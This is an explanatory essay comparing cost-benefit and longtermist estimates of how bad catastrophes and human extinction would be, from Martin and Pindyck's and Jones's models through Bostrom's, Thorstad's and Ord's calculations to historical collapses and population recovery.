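Martin and Pindyck wanted to compare catastrophes that kill people with catastrophes that make people poorer. They did this by finding how large a fall in consumption (what people spend on goods and services) would be as bad as a death. The surviving fraction of consumption, ε, is

ε = [1 + s(η − 1)]^(1/(1 − η))

Here s is the value of a statistical life as a multiple of lifetime consumption, and η describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If s is 7, a middling estimate, and η is 2, then ε is one eighth, and one person's death is as bad as an 88% cut in that person's consumption.

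The same method can be applied to a whole population. With these numbers, a catastrophe that kills 5% of people, roughly like the 1918 flu, is as bad as cutting everyone's consumption by 26%. If it kills 10%, the equivalent cut is 41%. But if it kills everyone, the formula gives an equivalent cut of only 87.5%. By that measure, extinction would be no worse than everyone living on an eighth of what they now consume. For the average American, that is about $7,000 a year, which is more than many people live on today. The formula may be reasonable for a pandemic, but it is little help in judging how bad extinction would be.

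In the full model, pandemics and economic collapses recur at random. Martin and Pindyck use it to estimate what share of consumption society would permanently give up to prevent each kind of disaster. In their lower-risk case, a pandemic occurs every 50 years on average and kills about 4% of the population. Society would give up about 10% of consumption to avoid pandemics and about 23% to avoid economic collapses. In a riskier case, with pandemics twice as frequent and economic contractions smaller but much more frequent, the figures are 18% and 31%.

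These amounts depend on each other. In the lower-risk case, about two fifths of the value of preventing pandemics exists only because economic collapses are also possible. A collapse would leave people poorer, and further losses hurt poorer people more. Preventing both disasters is also worth less than the sum of preventing each one separately. An earlier presentation, *Death and Destruction* (Martin and Pindyck, 2017), gives an example of five catastrophes that would each be worth preventing on its own, although the best policy might be to prevent only three. Each project is so expensive that paying for it changes what society can afford to spend on the others.

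Martin and Pindyck defend using the value of a statistical life by arguing that even a severe pandemic gives each person only a small chance of dying. They acknowledge that the measure doesn't work when added up across a country, because it values the lives of all Americans at about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of US output over the next 40 years. They therefore tried much lower values. With s at 2 or 3, preventing pandemics is still worth 4–9% of consumption, so their case for spending more holds even when each life is valued much lower. But their defence doesn't apply to a war that kills 99% of people, because each person who faces such a war has a very high chance of dying.

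### How much to spend on AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) applied the same price to extinction caused by AI. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year of US output per person, though people would be paying to protect all their remaining years. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

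In his model, people decide how much of their income to spend on reducing a single extinction risk that arrives at the end of a period of several years. Spending more leaves them less to consume now but makes them more likely to enjoy the rest of their lives. If a share s of income goes on reducing the risk (a different s from Martin and Pindyck's), the best choice satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × size of the risk × value of remaining life

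Effectiveness is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%, and the value of remaining life is measured in years of consumption. Jones starts with deliberately low figures, using an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1%, and remaining life worth 180 years of consumption. Multiplying them gives 1.8%, so even this rough calculation supports spending nearly 2% of output a year.

In his main case, the risk is 1% and arrives after ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's output would remove half of that removable half. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

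A simplified formula for the same case gives 40%. It doesn't account for each further sacrifice hurting more as people consume less, and only partly accounts for diminishing returns to spending. These simplifications are valid only when spending is small, and Jones notes that 40% is far too large. With a risk of 0.5%, the formula gives about 10%, much closer to the full model's 8.3%.

Jones changed the assumptions one at a time, still giving no weight to future generations:

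| Assumption changed | Best yearly spending, share of output |
|---|---|
| None (main case) | 15.8% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |

He also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the uncertain values at random from ranges he considered plausible, such as 0% to 2% for the extinction risk. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was at least 1% in 65% of simulations and zero in 33%, typically because the risk was very low or spending hardly reduced it. In the main case, lowering the assumed risk to 0.1% is enough to make spending nothing the best choice.

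These percentages reflect the ranges Jones chose, so they don't mean there is a 65% chance that spending at least 1% is right. The least certain figure is how much risk the money would remove. Economists can estimate the value of a life from decades of data on dangerous jobs, but they have no such data on how spending changes the chance of extinction. The value of a life matters less, because halving it roughly halves the best level of spending, to 8.3%, which would still be a very large programme.

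Jones then adds a modest concern for future people. He counts one future generation as large as today's population and values each life in it at twice the remaining life of an average American. This triples the value at stake and raises optimal spending from 15.8% to 29.5%. Anyone who thinks thousands of generations are at stake would add far more value.

Jones assumes that AI will be built. In an earlier paper, he considered how much risk AI's benefits would justify, as Bostrom does in his paper on the timing of superintelligence.

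### Cost-benefit analysis without future generations

Shulman and Thornley also argue that governments can justify much more prevention without valuing future generations. They consider measures that include advanced protective equipment, early detection of new pathogens, nuclear arms agreements and research on AI safety. They expect these to cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation has four steps:

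1. A global catastrophe, by their definition, kills at least 5 billion people out of fewer than 9 billion. Each American's risk of death therefore falls by at least 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves an expected 181,500 lives.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest of the Transportation Department's 2021 figures, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting the benefit by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost.

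Their preferred assumptions are more favourable. If the measures reduce the risk by 0.5 percentage points, each life is worth $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. About 80% of the life years saved would go to Americans who are already alive.

The margin is smaller when Shulman and Thornley use QALYs. At $100,000 per QALY, the same 0.1-point reduction is worth about $412 billion, slightly more than the package costs. At $50,000, a threshold that American researchers often cite, it would be worth half that, less than the cost of the whole package. Shulman and Thornley consider the lower threshold out of date because it does not account for inflation or rising incomes since the 1990s. They believe many of the individual measures would still be worth their cost at that threshold.

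The weakest part of the argument is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction. They support it by imagining a large set of worlds like ours and claiming that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. That seems modest for such a broad programme, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement. At their lowest value of a life, the programme would not pay for itself if the reduction were below about 0.06 percentage points.

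Discounting has a much larger effect on benefits further in the future. At 3% a year, 2.6 million lives saved in 500 years count the same as one life saved now. An analysis that used this rate would therefore give distant generations almost no weight, even if it included them.

Shulman and Thornley expect that a government that gave great weight to future generations would pay for prevention that costs too much to pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. It would probably also move money from preventing nuclear war to reducing the risks from AI and pandemics, which they consider more likely to end humanity's future. And it would build refuges where a small group could survive a disaster and restart civilization. Refuges do badly in a count of lives saved because they save few people now alive, but they could preserve nearly all of humanity's long-term potential.

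Shulman and Thornley think these differences would have little effect on existential risk, because the best ways of reducing it already pass an ordinary test and later measures add less. In their example, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen spreads beyond 1,000 people and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research that halves the first chance would reduce the total risk by 0.5 percentage points. But if early detection has already halved the second chance, safer research reduces the total risk by only 0.25 percentage points.

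Shulman and Thornley would justify spending on refuges by people's concern for others. Cost-benefit analysis can include what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments, and US officials have already done this when assessing rules on access for disabled people. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for the sake of the long-term future, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on it. Shulman and Thornley oppose going much further than voters want. They argue that no democracy could sustain a policy based on the overwhelming importance of future generations, because it could demand extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk.

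Their argument is strongest for interventions that reduce both deaths and existential risk, as most work on AI safety probably would. It is much weaker when these goals conflict, as they would if faster AI development saved lives but raised the risk of a takeover that killed nobody. Counting only deaths would justify the faster development no matter how much it raised that risk.

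## Estimates of how many future lives are at stake

A government that counts future people can't compare lives saved now with a rise in existential risk until it has some idea how many future people there might be. The basic estimate multiplies the number of people alive at any one time by how long humanity lasts, and divides by the length of a life:

Future lives = population × duration ÷ lifespan

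The result is the future-lives multiplier, which converts a fraction of potential into a number of lives. If the future would hold 10^16 (10 quadrillion) lives, an event that removes half the potential is as bad as losing 5 × 10^15 of them, assuming that possible people count and all lives are equally good. The multiplier matters when comparing a loss of potential with a number of deaths. Extinction and an AI takeover can be compared without it, because each removes a share of the same future.

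The figure of 10^16 comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He assumed, following Parfit, that Earth will stay habitable for a billion years, that at least a billion people could live on it sustainably, and that each would live a normal lifespan of about a century. A billion people for a billion years makes 10^18 years of life, and dividing by 100 gives 10^16 lives, more than a million for each person alive today. The assumed population is cautious, at about an eighth of today's, but the duration is much less cautious because it requires humanity to survive for the full billion years.

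### Space settlement and digital minds

Bostrom reached far larger totals by counting people who could live around other stars. For biological humans, he assumed that one star in a thousand has a planet where a billion people could live for a billion years. Each planet would support 10^18 years of life, and his figures imply that humans could reach about 10^16 of them before the expansion of the universe carries them away. The total is 10^34 years of life, or 10^32 lives of a century each.

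Replacing people with computer simulations of human brains raises the total to 10^54 years of experience. Bostrom assumed that computers powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations a second and that a brain performs 10^17, so each star could run 10^25 minds at once. Over a typical star's life of 5 billion years, those minds would have 5 × 10^34 years of experience, and his figures allow for about 2 × 10^19 stars. Most of the increase comes from assuming 10^25 minds around a star instead of a billion people on a planet.

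A passage from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, reprinted in the online post *How big is the cosmic endowment*, gives an even higher estimate of at least 10^58 simulated lives. Bostrom assumed that no alien civilization has claimed any of the stars, and one reader replied that fast-expanding aliens could leave humanity with a much smaller share. Another reader questioned using lives as the unit, because digital beings might be copyable, almost immortal, or parts of a swarm with no clear individuals, and it is hard to say how many human lives a swarm is worth.

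### From possible lives to expected lives

Bostrom's totals describe what the available resources could support. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, tried to estimate how many lives we should expect. Humans have existed for so long that the natural risk of extinction is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year, and mammal species typically last between 1 and 10 million years. Newberry estimated that a humanity that stays on Earth would have at least 100 trillion future lives, assuming it lasts a million years with 11 billion lives per century.

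Energy sets the limit in the larger scenarios. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much power as reaches the Earth, so Newberry multiplied the Earth's population by two billion to get the capacity of the Solar System. For digital minds, Newberry assumed that 1% of the available sunlight could run minds that each use about as much power as a human brain. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, used six of these scenarios:

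| Scenario | Duration in centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Earth, digital minds | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 |
| Solar System, digital minds | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 |
| Milky Way, digital minds | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 |

Calculating an expected number also requires a probability for each row. Greaves and MacAskill argue that the exact probabilities matter less than one might think, because the largest scenario with any real chance of happening contributes most of the average. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way contributes 10^32 expected lives, regardless of how the other 99.99% is divided. A 50% chance that there are no future people would only halve the total. According to *Paper summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about their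 article, they conclude that any reasonable estimate is at least 10^24. Newberry estimates around 10^30.

Newberry also describes a very sceptical reader who gives humanity no chance of settling the Milky Way and a 1 in 10,000 chance of settling the Solar System, and who expects only a trillionth of future resources to go to digital minds. Newberry reports that this reader should still expect 10^28 lives. But multiplying the reader's figures by the Solar System's 10^27 lives gives only about 10^23, so the reported figure seems about 100,000 times too high for those inputs.

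Forecasts for the next few decades also show a gap between the likely number and the expected number. Shiller (2025), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, finds that AI companions and assistants would probably make up most digital minds, but that the expected number depends mainly on unlikely scenarios with huge numbers of simulated characters or artificial office workers. Shiller counts AI systems by observable traits such as agency and personality, so his totals don't show how many of them would have any welfare.

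### A millionth of a percentage point

Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. This figure is the product of the risk reduction (10^-8) and an estimated 10^16 future lives.

He made a stronger claim about digital minds. Even if the figure of 10^52 digital lives has only a 1% chance of being correct, he wrote, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth 10^20 lives. His inputs give 10^30 (10^52 × 10^-2 × 10^-20), so he understated his result by a factor of ten billion. The error hardly affects his argument, since either number is far larger than the world's population.

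Even the first claim holds only if humanity, once it escapes the danger, survives for the whole billion years. If every later century instead carried a 1% risk of extinction, humanity could expect to last about 100 more centuries. At Bostrom's billion lives per century, 10^11 lives would be at stake, and the same cut in risk would be worth 1,000 lives instead of 100 million.

The philosopher David Thorstad has developed this objection furthest. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (*Ethics*, 2024), he argues that estimates like Bostrom's often contain three mistakes: using the total risk over all time instead of the risk in each period, ignoring the background risk from other dangers, and neglecting how populations grow and shrink. His 2023 working paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, gives the calculations.

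If the risk of extinction is r in each century, the chance that it happens at some point in N centuries is

Cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − r)^N

For humanity to have even a 10^-8 chance of surviving a billion years (ten million centuries), the risk per century, r, would have to be about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6). Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15–20%, roughly 100,000 times higher. Starting from such high risks, cutting cumulative risk by even 10^-8 would mean making every century enormously safer, and people today have little control over dangers a million centuries away. The objection is weaker against someone who already expects later centuries to be safe, because making the present slightly safer would then be enough.

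### Why one century's risk is worth one century

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad uses a simple model from Toby Ord to show how much depends on later risk. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is

V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

With a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

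Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f, and later risks stay the same.

1. The risk falls from r to (1 − f)r, so the chance of surviving the century rises by f × r.
2. Survival secures this century's value and the expected value of everything after it, which is v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r.
3. The gain is f × r × v/r = f × v.

Halving a 20% risk is worth exactly as much as halving a 2% risk, because it removes more risk but the survivors can expect a shorter future, and the two effects cancel out. Removing all of this century's risk would be worth only as much as one century.

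Suppose 10 billion people are alive at any time and each lives for 80 years. Over a billion years, that makes 1.25 × 10^17 lives. If the extinction risk is 1% a century, the expected number is about 1.25 × 10^12, a hundred thousand times smaller. Cutting this century's risk from 1% to 0.9% adds a tenth of a century to humanity's expected future, or 1.25 billion lives. With no risk in later centuries, the same cut would add 1.25 × 10^14 expected lives.

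The same cut would save an expected 8.2 million people now alive, so the 1.25 billion future lives still outnumber the present ones by about 150 to 1. Thorstad's model removes the astronomical figures, but it still implies that extinction would be far worse than the deaths of people now alive.

He also tried assumptions that favour longtermists. If the value of each century grows linearly (the tenth is worth ten times the first), cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth half of the present century. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries. At a risk of 0.2% per century, the figures rise to 50 and 49,950 centuries. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every century for ever, starting from 20%, is worth only five ninths of a century. The values are large only when the risk is already low, which is a problem for the argument that preventing extinction matters enormously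 because extinction is so likely.

Background risk similarly lowers the value of reducing a single danger. In 2017, Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the benefit of spending $250 billion on biosecurity to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by a relative 1%. They assumed that Earth would otherwise support 10 billion people for a million years. If the biological risk is 2% a century, their method gives a cost of 12.5 cents per year of life saved. When Thorstad added other dangers, for a total risk of 20% a century, the cost rose to $50. When he also assumed that the money would reduce biological risk only in this century, it rose to $250. With the lowest of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates of biological risk, the corrected cost is $3.1 million. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

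### The time of perils

The usual reply is that the risk won't stay the same. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilizations pass through a "time of perils" when they first gain the power to destroy themselves, and that those that learn to control it become much safer. If so, the value of reducing risk now depends on how long the dangerous period lasts and how safe the world is afterwards. The table shows the results of Thorstad's formula for this case when this century's risk is cut from 20% to 18%.

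| Risk per century after this one | Value of the cut, in centuries |
|---|---|
| 20% for ever | 0.1 |
| 20% for one more century, then 0.1% | 16 |
| 20% for one more century, then 1 in a million | 16,000 |
| 20% for 19 more centuries, then 1 in a million | About 290 |

Thorstad accepts that a time of perils is the best way to hold both that risk is high today and that reducing it has astronomical value, but thinks there is little support for the idea. For the value to be astronomical, the risk has to fall soon by several orders of magnitude and never rise again. The second row shows that a smaller drop isn't enough.

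Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, answers that a future with almost no risk doesn't need to be probable. The blogger supposes a 10% chance that humanity can reach such a state and a 10% chance that nothing else kills everyone first. Together, these make preventing extinction 100 times less valuable than it would be if safety were guaranteed, a small reduction for a number like 10^52. One commenter objected that the case for longtermism now depends on dangerous technology also being able to remove every other danger, and on people using it to create a vast population, which many funders might not accept.

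Another reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, distinguishes risks by their source. The risk from asteroids and nuclear weapons accumulates for as long as humanity is exposed to them. Building superintelligent AI may instead be more of a one-time risk, much of which is gone once humanity has survived it. It may also be impossible, in which case it poses no danger. A benevolent superintelligence might even remove the other dangers, which would make AI both the main threat and the main reason to expect safety.

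The essay also considers whether a constant annual risk of extinction gives plausible results over long periods. The Stern Review, a British government report on climate economics, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. If that continued, humanity would have a 99.3% chance of dying out within 5,000 years and less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000. The essay finds the annual figure plausible but those results far too pessimistic, and gives a 5–10% probability that something will secure humanity's survival for the long term. When asked why this probability was not 0.5% or 50%, the writer called it a subjective judgement.

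In the worked example with 10 billion people, a 5% chance of lasting the full billion years gives 6.25 × 10^15 expected lives, 5,000 times as many as a constant 1% risk. The replies refute any calculation that treats the constant rate as known. But the new total depends almost entirely on the 5% figure, and nobody has evidence that would distinguish a 5% chance from a 0.05% chance.

### Uncertainty about the rate of risk

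The philosopher Christian Tarsney built a more detailed model, which Thorstad describes in his working paper. A million dollars can either buy 10,000 QALYs for certain or slightly raise the chance, p, that humanity survives the next thousand years. If it survives, it spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, and each settled star adds 5% of the Earth's value. With n(st) for the number of stars within reach at speed s after time t, the value of the second option is

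p × ∫ (v_e + v_s × n(st)) × e^(−rt) dt

Here v_e is the value of life on Earth, v_s is the value of life around each settled star, and r is the yearly risk of extinction from then on. Trying to protect the future is the better choice only if r is below 0.000135, or about 1.3% per century. Thorstad thinks settlers would spread more slowly, because people rarely leave a new home until it becomes crowded. If each planet takes a thousand years to fill and the next star is five light years away, the risk must be below about 0.145% per century.

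These thresholds assume that we know r. A reader of *Extinction risk and longtermism* praised Tarsney for also considering uncertainty about r itself, which can change the answer completely. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the extinction risk is 1% a century and a 1% chance that it is one in a million. The average risk is 0.99%, which suggests a future of about 101 centuries. But the expected duration has to average over the two possible futures:

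0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = about 10,100 centuries

Using the average risk makes the estimate 100 times too small. It also obscures that 99% of the expected future comes from a possibility we consider only 1% likely.

### If the population shrinks

Humanity may survive without being very numerous. Bostrom, Newberry, and Greaves and MacAskill mostly estimate how many people a place could support, whereas demographers consider how many children people will have. According to Thorstad, women worldwide now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than 5 in 1965, and most demographers expect the world's population to peak this century and then fall.

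The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears extended these trends. Thorstad reports that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, they project that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even with no risk of extinction. At 1.8 births, the total is still only about 30 billion. The total stays small because each generation is smaller than the last by a fixed proportion. If a steady population requires two births per woman, 1.66 births make each generation 83% as large as the one before, and all later generations together contain only about five times as many people as the first.

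This reverses Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone. If the survivors of the 99% war kept the same low fertility, they would have only 1% as many descendants as humanity would have had without the war, so killing them too would add very little to the loss. Parfit's conclusion requires the population to recover. Thorstad cites Alexandrie and Eden, who find that wars and famines in the coming decades could reduce the number of future people by 1% to 10% as much as extinction would.

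Some groups still have large families, and their descendants might eventually make up most of the population. Thorstad answers that fertility is falling quickly even in these groups, that children only partly inherit their parents' views on family size, and that this shift in the population would take many centuries. Better technology might also make raising children easier, but washing machines, disposable nappies and shorter working hours haven't stopped the decline in fertility. He accepts that digital minds could behave differently, since someone could program them to want to expand.

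A projection over two thousand years is very uncertain, though. Bentham's Bulldog again replies that if there is a 1% chance that people will try to fill the space available to them, low fertility reduces the expected number of lives by a factor of only about 100. Geruso and Spears's projection is much better evidence about the likely population than about the expected population.

The table compares the estimates by how many future lives a one-percentage-point cut in this century's extinction risk would save. The cut would also save an expected 82 million people alive today.

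| Basis | Future lives at stake | Future lives saved by a one-point cut | Future lives per present life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geruso and Spears, middle of range | 25 billion | 250 million | 3 |
| 10 billion people, 1% risk per century | 1.25 × 10^12 | 12.5 billion | 150 |
| Newberry, Earth only | 10^14 | 10^12 | 12,000 |
| Bostrom, Earth only | 10^16 | 10^14 | 1.2 million |
| Greaves and MacAskill, minimum | 10^24 | 10^22 | 1.2 × 10^14 |
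| Bostrom, digital minds | 10^52 | 10^50 | 1.2 × 10^42 |

In the first row, a one-percentage-point rise in extinction risk means 250 million fewer expected future lives, about as many people as die from all causes in four years. In every other row, the loss is larger than the number of people alive today. The number of deaths that would be as bad as a given existential risk therefore depends far more on which future someone expects than on economists' estimates of the value of a life.

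### Tiny probabilities of vast populations

Very large estimates of future lives can lead to choices that most people would find absurd. Suppose 10^52 lives are at stake, and a donor can either save a billion people for certain or reduce the chance of extinction by 10^-20. The second option saves an expected 10^32 lives, so anyone who simply maximises expected value must choose it and let a billion people die, even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing. Philosophers call the willingness to make such trades fanaticism. Bostrom suggested that one might accept this kind of conclusion, but noted unresolved problems with extremely small chances and infinite values. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that their argument may depend on how we treat very small probabilities.

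*Extinction risk and longtermism* replies that a 5–10% chance of long-term survival isn't tiny. That addresses whether a vast future is likely, but not whether a given action would make any difference to it. Shulman and Thornley's programme for the United States would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 1 in 1,000, and workers and regulators already respond to risks ten times smaller. One person's donation, however, might change the odds by less than one in a billion.

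Some philosophers would avoid fanaticism by ignoring probabilities below a certain level. But if a million donors each had a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing extinction, together they would have a chance of about 1 in 10,000, which seems well worth taking. If they all ignored chances below 1 in a billion, none of them would donate.

Probabilities may also fall as the promised populations grow. One of Bentham's Bulldog's commenters noted that in ordinary life, offers of larger rewards often have lower expected payoffs, and saw no reason why this should change when the rewards become astronomical. Bentham's Bulldog argues that any doubt about how fast the probabilities fall is enough to make the expected population huge again. A one-in-a-trillion chance of a population vastly greater than 10^52 will dominate the expected population, and any chance of an infinite population makes that expectation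 infinite.

The same commenter pointed out that if a small chance of infinite value makes one action infinitely good, then every action is infinitely good, because some such chance remains whatever people do. The multiplier would then be infinite for every option, so a government could not use it to choose among them.

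## Catastrophes that are survived: history and models of lasting damage

Applying the future-lives multiplier to a disaster with survivors requires estimating what fraction of humanity's potential the disaster destroys, which depends on how well the survivors rebuild. Philosophers have worked out how to calculate this fraction once the later course of history is known. Estimating that course is much harder, and the evidence comes from past collapses and a few models.

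### The area under a curve

Nick Beckstead's dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), uses the basic method of dividing the future into periods, giving each a value that doesn't depend on when it happens, and adding up the values. If humanity lasts 100 trillion years, the whole future is worth a trillion average centuries.

Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, does the same with a graph. Time runs along the bottom, the height of the curve is the value humanity achieves at each moment, v(t), and the area under the curve is the value of the whole future:

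V = ∫ v(t) dt from 0 to τ = v̄ × τ

Here τ is how long humanity lasts and v̄ is the average height. A catastrophe replaces this trajectory with a new one, v*(t), and the area between the two curves is the damage. Ord describes four simple changes, which one formula combines:

v*(t) = γ_v × v(γ_t × t + δ_t) + δ_v

A negative δ_t moves the curve to the right, which is a delay. A γ_t below 1 stretches it, so everything from then on happens more slowly. A negative δ_v lowers the curve by a fixed amount, which Ord calls a loss, and a γ_v below 1 lowers it by a fixed proportion, which he calls a diminution. A catastrophe can also shorten the curve by making later extinction more likely. Ord represents near-term extinction risk with another factor, which multiplies the value of the whole future.

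The method works with any theory that lets people assign value to particular times and add it up, which rules out views that rank futures by the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. Ord also gives distant years the same weight as near ones, unlike most economists.

The table applies his formulas to a hypothetical future lasting a billion years. Its value rises from 1 unit a year today to an eventual 10 and averages 9, so the total is 9 billion units.

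| Change | What is lost | Units lost |
|---|---|---|
| 100-year delay, humanity's end date fixed | (final value − present value) × 100 | 900 |
| 100-year delay that postpones the end too | −(present value) × 100 | −100, a gain |
| Progress permanently 1% slower, end date fixed | (final value − average value) × about 1% of τ | 10 million |
| Loss of 0.01 units every year | 0.01 × τ | 10 million |
| Diminution of 1% | 1% of v̄ × τ | 90 million |
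| Near-term chance of survival falls from 80% to 79% | 1/80 of v̄ × τ | 113 million |

The 1% diminution is 100,000 times as bad as the 100-year delay. The ratio is the same in a future that never improves, if the delay wipes out a century completely, because 1% of a billion years is 10 million years, which is 100,000 times as long as a century.

A fixed loss, unlike a proportional one, doesn't grow as civilization does. Ord's examples of things that could cause a fixed loss include the destruction of an ecosystem, a species or a work of art. A delay, by contrast, does more damage if the future will be much better than the present. If the world were eventually worth 100,000 times as much each year as it is now, a 100-year delay would be as bad as permanently losing 1% of today's value.

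### What a delay costs

The first two rows of the table differ only in whether the catastrophe also postpones humanity's end. If the end has an outside cause, such as the Sun making the Earth uninhabitable, a century spent rebuilding means civilization spends 100 fewer years at its highest level. But if humanity will eventually destroy itself with some invention, a collapse might delay that invention by 100 years too, in which case civilization would spend just as long at its highest level.

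The second row is a gain because Ord's formula counts the extra years as being as good as years today. Years of famine and disorder would be worth less, perhaps nothing, and some might be worse than nothing.

Ord argues in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that our deep uncertainty about whether progress also brings humanity's end closer undermines a standard case for faster progress. The same uncertainty applies to the harm done by a setback.

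A delay may also matter because it keeps people in a dangerous period for longer. Beckstead's rough calculation assumes a 1% chance of war between major nuclear powers over the next century, a 1% chance that it becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1% chance that this causes extinction. If faster development got humanity through the period in 99 years instead of 100, the chance of war would fall from 1% to 0.99%, and the risk of extinction would fall by 10^-8. Beckstead expects humanity to last at least 10 billion years on average, so this reduction is worth 100 years of civilization.

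On the same figures, a one-year setback would mean losing 100 expected years. Beckstead accepts that someone else might calculate that faster development raises the risk by as much, but he doubts that the effects cancel out exactly. So the long-term harm from a recoverable catastrophe may depend less on how long recovery takes than on how dangerous the world is in the meantime.

### Which changes last

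Beckstead (2013), in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, calls a lasting change in the course of history a trajectory change. He distinguishes this from an action's short-run benefits and from its effect on the speed of development. Thomas Edison's invention of the light bulb mostly sped up development, since someone else would have invented it later. Beckstead counts the creation of the US Constitution and the rise of Christianity as trajectory changes. The Constitution could easily have been different, and it is now hard to change.

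He treats preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme case of a trajectory change. *Past and future trajectory changes* limits the term to improvements made by means other than preventing such a catastrophe, and requires them to be "sticky". Under this narrower definition, a nuclear war that left survivors with permanently worse institutions could still count if it wasn't bad enough to be existential.

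Beckstead thinks that persistent changes in values and social norms could make the future a hundredth, a thousandth or a millionth worse without any drastic change. A millionth of a billion-year future is a thousand years. Bostrom replied that philosophers could keep weakening a rule like maxipok until it meant only "do what is best". A measure of lasting damage still has to include these smaller losses.

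Ord raises a more serious difficulty. Later generations might have made the same change anyway, or they might undo it. A forgotten scientific discovery isn't a permanent loss if somebody rediscovers it, while the extinction of a species probably is permanent. Changes in values may be especially persistent because, as Beckstead notes, people who hold the new values might not think anything is wrong.

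The total loss from a catastrophe depends heavily on how quickly the damage fades. If a catastrophe leaves the world 1% worse and this shortfall halves every century, the total loss is about 1.4 years of value. If the shortfall never fades, the loss over a billion years is 10 million years of value. Ord suggests calling an effect lasting if it persists for at least a tenth of humanity's future, which here means 100 million years. Written history covers about 5,000 years, so it can include examples of damage that faded but is too short to show that any damage is lasting in this sense.

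### What past collapses show

The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's population in the mid-fourteenth century, and the population took roughly two centuries to recover. Farming, writing, universities and most states survived, and labourers in much of western Europe earned higher wages because there were fewer of them. In the long run, the plague looks like a delay at worst. But we cannot rule out that it changed Europe's direction, for better or worse, because we have no plague-free Europe to compare.

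The end of the Bronze Age in the eastern Mediterranean, around 1177 BCE, is closer to what people usually mean by collapse. A network of states fell over several decades. Greece lost writing for roughly four centuries, until Greeks adapted the Phoenician alphabet. They recovered writing because a neighbouring people still had it, and after a global collapse there might be no such neighbours.

Luke Kemp's Mortality of States dataset, described in Beard and Hobson's *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024), gives start and end dates for more than 440 states between 3100 BCE and 2021. Kemp defines a state as a set of centralised institutions that forcibly extract resources from a population in a defined territory and impose rules on it.

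Earlier studies were much smaller. Samuel Arbesman's study of 42 empires found that their risk of ending was constant, so an empire was as likely to fall at the age of 20 as at 200. If that holds generally, states don't become safer as they age. A study of 22 Chinese dynasties instead found that lifespans followed a power law, in which most are short and a few are very long. Kemp considers both studies limited, because the first stops at 600 CE and the second covers a single country.

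These lifespans are a poor guide to how often societies collapse, because Kemp's dates mark any major change in a state's form, function or sovereignty. Rome's change from republic to empire counts as an end, and so do some Chinese coups that only replaced the ruling family. Kemp also left out 30 societies because it was unclear whether they were states or because their dates were too uncertain. These include the Maya, the Indus Valley civilization and Rapa Nui (Easter Island), which appear in many accounts of collapse. Kemp calls the dataset provisional and says separating real collapses from changes of ruler would make it far more useful.

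The history is good evidence that human populations can recover from very large losses when some nearby societies remain intact. It is weaker evidence about recovery from a global collapse. Most people in earlier societies grew food or lived close to those who did, whereas billions now depend on fuel, fertiliser and long-distance trade. Modern survivors would have some advantages, though, including far more written knowledge, kept in many more places.

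### Rebuilding after a global collapse

A war that killed 99% of people today would leave 82 million, far more than were alive when the first Egyptian dynasties began. If the population then grew by 1% a year, it would return to 8.2 billion in about 460 years. At 0.1% a year, which is fast by the standards of most pre-industrial history, it would take about 4,600 years. Neither recovery would happen if birth rates were as low as they are in many rich countries today.

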